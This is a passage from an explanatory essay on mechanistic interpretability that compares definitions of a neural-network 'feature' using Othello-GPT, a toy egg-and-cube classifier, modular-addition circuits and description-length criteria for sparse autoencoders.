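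The definition based on large networks is attractive because it doesn't mention human understanding, but nobody knows how to apply it. Lewis Smith, the critic of the strong feature hypothesis, asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. A large network might devote one neuron to dogs and another to greyhounds, and a larger one might add a neuron for each famous greyhound. Unless larger networks eventually stop adding such neurons, the definition doesn't produce a fixed list of features.

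### Directions and what they stand for

The word "feature" is also ambiguous in a simpler way. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, points out that researchers use it both for things inside a network and for things outside it. In 2020, Olah's team wrote that weights connect features to one another, which puts features inside the network, but they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are in the image. Philosophers call the inner thing the vehicle of a representation and what it stands for the content, as when a blue line on a map is the vehicle and the river is the content.

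This distinction helps sort out several disputes about features. The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about vehicles, namely that they are directions. Whether the weekdays form one circle or seven directions is also a question about vehicles, but whether the arcs between the days represent anything is a question about content. In Othello-GPT, "black" and "mine" are different contents, and the first linear probes failed because they were trained to detect "black" instead of "mine". The latent labeled "living room" that did not activate on the French phrase had a working vehicle but a misleading label.

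Finding a vehicle doesn't tell us its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what makes a direction stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things. The answer could depend on the inputs that activate it, its effect on the output, the training examples or its relations to other vehicles. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned some of these ideas into tests, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise as three conditions:

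- Information: a probe can recover the property from the activation vectors.
- Use: removing the information makes the network worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: inserting the information into the vector for an input without the property makes the network more likely to treat the input as having it.

The last condition reflects the idea that a representation must be able to be wrong. The Othello edits meet it because they make the network predict moves that would be legal only if a disc had changed color.

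Even these tests may not settle what a feature represents. Suppose that every egg a network has seen was blue and every cube red. A direction that stands for "blue" and one that stands for "egg" would then pass the same tests on those pictures. We would need a picture of a red egg to tell them apart. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the sentiment and topic of a text, which we can't separate unless one sometimes changes without the other.

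Joshi's team call every subspace of the representation a feature and treat its meaning as a separate question that needs its own evidence. This definition is tidy, but it means any direction we pick counts as a feature of the network.

Other theories hold that an internal pattern represents something by sharing its structure. The weekday circle could then represent the week because consecutive days are next to each other on it. A single direction has much less structure to compare, so these theories suit circles and curves better than they suit most proposed features.

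General talk of features also hides the difference between representing an object or property and representing a whole fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, a point Williams and colleagues credit to David Chalmers. A list of active directions for "Paris", "capital" and "France" doesn't represent that fact, for the same reason that red + square + blue + circle doesn't specify which shape is red. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, adds that a network may have several kinds of vehicle, and that we should distinguish the contents stored in its weights from those carried by its activation vectors.

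### Eggs and cubes

A made-up task shows how several lists of features can describe one layer equally well. A network classifies twenty pictures as blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs or red cubes. Suppose one of its layers stores colour as a first number, 1 for blue and −1 for red, and shape as a second, 1 for an egg and −1 for a cube. A blue egg is then (1, 1) and a red cube is (−1, −1).

We could say that this layer has two features, colour and shape. We could also say that it has four, one for each kind of object, with directions along the diagonals. Or we could list twenty, one for each picture. All three lists give the right vector for every picture.

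Colour and shape seem to be the true features, especially if we built the network ourselves to store them. They also let us predict something new. If we have seen the vectors for a blue egg, a blue cube and a red egg, we can work out the one for a red cube:

(1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1)

The list of four objects doesn't lead to this prediction, and neither does the list of pictures.

But the next layer may not read colour and shape separately. The simplest way to score the answer "blue egg" is to take the dot product with (1, 1), the direction for "blue egg". This gives 2 for a blue egg, 0 for a blue cube or a red egg, and −2 for a red cube. Earlier layers would then write colour and shape, while the next layer would read the four kinds of object, so we couldn't choose between the two lists even by looking at how the network uses the vector.

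Suppose a furry surface makes a blue egg more likely, a translucent surface makes a blue cube more likely, and the network records these properties too. The average vectors for the four objects then no longer lie in one plane, so colour and shape don't fully describe them. A sparse autoencoder might do better with four latents, and a very wide one might do better still with twenty.

The three lists lie on a spectrum from memorisation to primitives, with case analysis in between. Memorisation gives every input its own entry. Case analysis sorts inputs into groups and describes what happens in each. Primitives are the basic variables and operations of the algorithm that the network runs.

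Descriptions that fall short of primitives can still be useful. If a network treats all blue eggs alike, a tester can try a few instead of all of them, much as software engineers divide a program's inputs into classes that should behave the same way. For some knowledge, memorisation is probably the correct description. A celebrity's date of birth can't be worked out from their name, so a network has to store such facts one by one. But a list of cases can match the network on every input we have tested and still generalise differently to new ones.

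### Three accounts of one layer

Even when a network clearly runs an algorithm, its primitives can be hard to identify. A well-studied example is a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a twelve-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues, found that the network represents numbers by the sines and cosines of angles. To add two angles A and B in this form, it needs products such as cos A cos B, but a ReLU neuron can't multiply its inputs directly.

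The 2023 paper treated the block of neurons as a multiplier. Its researchers ran the block on every possible input and found that products of sines and cosines described the results well, but they didn't explain how the neurons produced them. One of the team later suggested that the neurons used the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximated each square with straight segments. For 3 and 5, the identity gives 16 − 1 = 15. This was a reasonable guess, since a few ReLU neurons can imitate a square quite well.

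It turned out to be wrong. *Modular Addition Without Black-boxes* showed that the block approximates an integral. In simplified form, with S for the total angle A + B and φ running through a full turn, the integral is

∫ ReLU(cos(S/2 + φ)) cos 2φ dφ = (2/3) cos S

An integral is the area under a curve, and we can estimate it by adding up narrow rectangles. Each neuron has its own value of φ and supplies one rectangle. With only twelve evenly spaced rectangles, the error is at most about 7 per cent of the largest possible value.

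The three accounts describe roughly the same output but imply different features, which could be products, squares, or slices of an area that mean little on their own. Checking every possible input wasn't enough to find the right account, and nobody could check every input to a language model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, under which the intermediate steps of an explanation must match the network's activations at every layer. This standard favours the integral over the squares, because the two imply different activity in individual neurons. It doesn't distinguish between the three lists for the eggs and cubes, which all reproduce the same vectors. One of the researchers who worked on modular addition knows of no feature that we can definitely call a primitive outside toy networks trained on algorithmic tasks.

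### Meaning as use

Smith argues that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, adapting Wittgenstein's remark about words. On this view, his loop counter has a clear meaning because the procedure stops when the counter reaches its limit.

He found a less hypothetical case while studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses. Some latents seemed to signal whether a noun was singular or plural, but the passages that most strongly activated them suggested more specific roles. A researcher who relied on those passages would have labeled the latents too narrowly for their role in the relative-clause circuit.

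Smith's regress argument about the rules of chess also applies to concepts. If a model understands dogs by activating a dog feature, we still have to explain how the dog feature understands dogs. Smith later thought that he should have been more confident in his 2024 essay, and that this objection had probably always been fatal to any version of the strong feature hypothesis in which each feature has one meaning that humans can understand.

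The objection works against anyone who thinks a direction has its meaning by itself, but it is less damaging to the idea that features are variables. A defender of that idea can reply that nothing needs to understand the dog direction, as long as later layers respond to it by making words like "bark" more likely. But the defender then concedes Smith's main point, because this reply explains the direction's meaning by what the network does with it.

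Smith accepts the theory's awkward consequence that a direction has no single meaning across the whole network if different circuits use it differently. A catalogue with one label per feature would then be wrong in places even if it listed every direction.

### The shortest description

Description length offers a way to choose features without mentioning meaning. Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine sending a network's activation vectors to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once, followed by the active latents and their strengths for each vector. Of all the dictionaries that reach a given accuracy, the best is the one that makes the message shortest. If k of n latents are active and each strength takes B bits, a vector takes about

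k × (B + log₂ n)

bits. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, this is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers in the vector takes 5,376 bits. The comparison flatters the autoencoder a little, because it explains only 93 per cent of the variance.

The criterion should also reject the useless dictionary that has one latent for every vector. Ayonrinde's team calculate that such a dictionary, covering every possible text of 128 tokens, would need 13,993 bits per vector. This seems to be a slip, since their formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than 1,405. In a real training set of eight billion vectors, identifying one would take only 33 bits, but the description would also have to include the dictionary, which contains every vector in full at 5,376 bits each. The ordinary dictionary has only 25,000 directions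 to store, which adds less than a fiftieth of a bit per vector when spread over the eight billion.

The criterion gave sensible results on pictures of handwritten digits. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, the narrowest learned small fragments and dots, while the widest learned shapes that looked like whole digits from the training data. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

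Minimising description length can also limit feature splitting. Suppose 10 per cent of pictures contain something blue and 10 per cent contain an egg. A dictionary could have two latents, "blue" and "egg", or three, "blue egg", "blue but not an egg" and "egg but not blue". A blue egg activates two latents in the first dictionary but only one in the second, so a sparsity penalty favours the second. The table shows the number of bits per picture needed to record which latents are active.

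| Share of pictures with a blue egg | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.86 |

If colour and shape are independent, blue eggs appear in 1 per cent of pictures and two latents are slightly better than three. If blue eggs are much more common, three are better. The preferred list of latents therefore depends on the pictures, and could change even if the network did not.

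It also depends on the reader. A code that took account of how often latents occur together would make both lists equally short, because we can work out either list from the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out such codes because they want people to be able to understand each latent separately. That is a sensible requirement for an explanation, but it comes from the limits of human memory, not from the network. The team don't guarantee that the latents are the true factors behind the data.

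Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that we can interpret a network only to a degree of precision that we choose, and that we also have to choose how to measure precision. Someone who wants to steer a model may accept a rough description that would be useless for a safety guarantee.

### Where the definitions part

The differences are clearer when we apply every definition to the same four cases. The last column covers a latent that responds to one word in a network with random weights.

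| Definition | Disc ownership in Othello-GPT | Circle of weekdays | Animals and attributes | Word latent, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property of the input | Yes | Yes | Both lists | Yes |
| Own neuron in a large enough network | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unit with a predictable effect | Yes | Yes | Both lists | No |
| Variable of the algorithm | Yes, though perhaps not for every move | As an input to the sum | Both lists | No |
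| Element of the shortest description | Not measured | Probably seven separate days | Animals | Yes |

The definitions conflict least over disc ownership, which helps explain why researchers so often use it as an example. The definitions conflict more over the weekdays. At 7 bits per number, two coordinates on the circle take 14 bits, while naming one of the seven days and giving its strength takes about 10. If nothing lies between the days, seven latents give the shorter description, even though moving a point around the circle has a predictable effect.

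For the imaginary model with 1,000 animals and 50 attributes, the gap is much wider. If each text mentions one animal, naming it and giving its strength takes about 17 bits, while giving the strengths of all the attributes takes 350. The shortest description therefore lists only animals, but definitions based on effects or algorithms allow both animals and attributes.

The latent from the untrained network is the best reason to reject a definition that requires only a good label and a compact dictionary. It responds to a real property of the input, and it may shorten the description because random layers largely preserve the pattern of which words are present. But the network has learned nothing, so this can't be what people mean when they claim to have found the features that a model uses. A definition must also require some evidence that the model uses the feature.

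How much evidence is needed depends on the claim. If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses requests, Joshi's team would conclude only that the intervention works under the conditions tested, not that it will work on new jailbreaks. Most research on language models supports the claim that some unit has a predictable effect, but little of it supports the stronger claim that the unit is a variable in the model's algorithm.

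Williams and colleagues would not regard this as a failure, because they doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They recommend judging each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why, but insist that explanations can be right or wrong about the network's own computation. The work on modular addition supports them, because the account based on squares was mistaken. The example of the eggs and cubes supports Williams and colleagues, since nothing in that layer makes one list correct and the others wrong.

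### Linear or just hard to understand?

If researchers can make no sense of a large part of a layer, the network may store variables there as directions that match no human concept, or it may not store them as directions at all. Barez and colleagues allow for the first possibility by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information, which need not have a natural description in human terms. Smith acknowledges that it is hard to design an experiment that tests linearity separately from understandability.

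Labels can't help here, so an experiment would have to test a direction by its effects. If an unlabelled direction is a linear feature, a dot product with it should predict what later layers do. Adding it should have a similar effect on many different inputs, and adding more of it should produce more of that effect. The recurrent networks with the onion code are an example of failure, because edits that treated positions as separate subspaces never worked in the smallest of them.

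The researchers could identify the onion code because they knew what the network had to remember and had a specific alternative to test. If the variable were unknown, they wouldn't know which inputs should share a value or what an edit should do. A direction that behaved consistently would be evidence for linearity, but failure to find one might only mean that the search was poor.

Researchers could check such tests on networks whose representations they already know. One team could build a network that stores a loop counter along a direction and another that stores it in a non-linear code. A second team would then try to tell the two apart without knowing what either network stores. If the second team succeeded reliably, researchers would have some reason to trust its method on the unlabelled latents of a language model.

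The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis would still be harder to test than a claim about any single variable. Smith thinks it implies that sufficiently wide or well-tuned autoencoders should converge on one set of features, but he knew of no evidence that they do, even in toy models. The atomic-feature researchers later found agreement between dictionaries, which is some evidence of convergence, but mainly for common features in embedding models.

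Convergence wouldn't make the features understandable either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true. The conjecture could be false even if a network stored every variable along a direction and different autoencoders all found the same directions.
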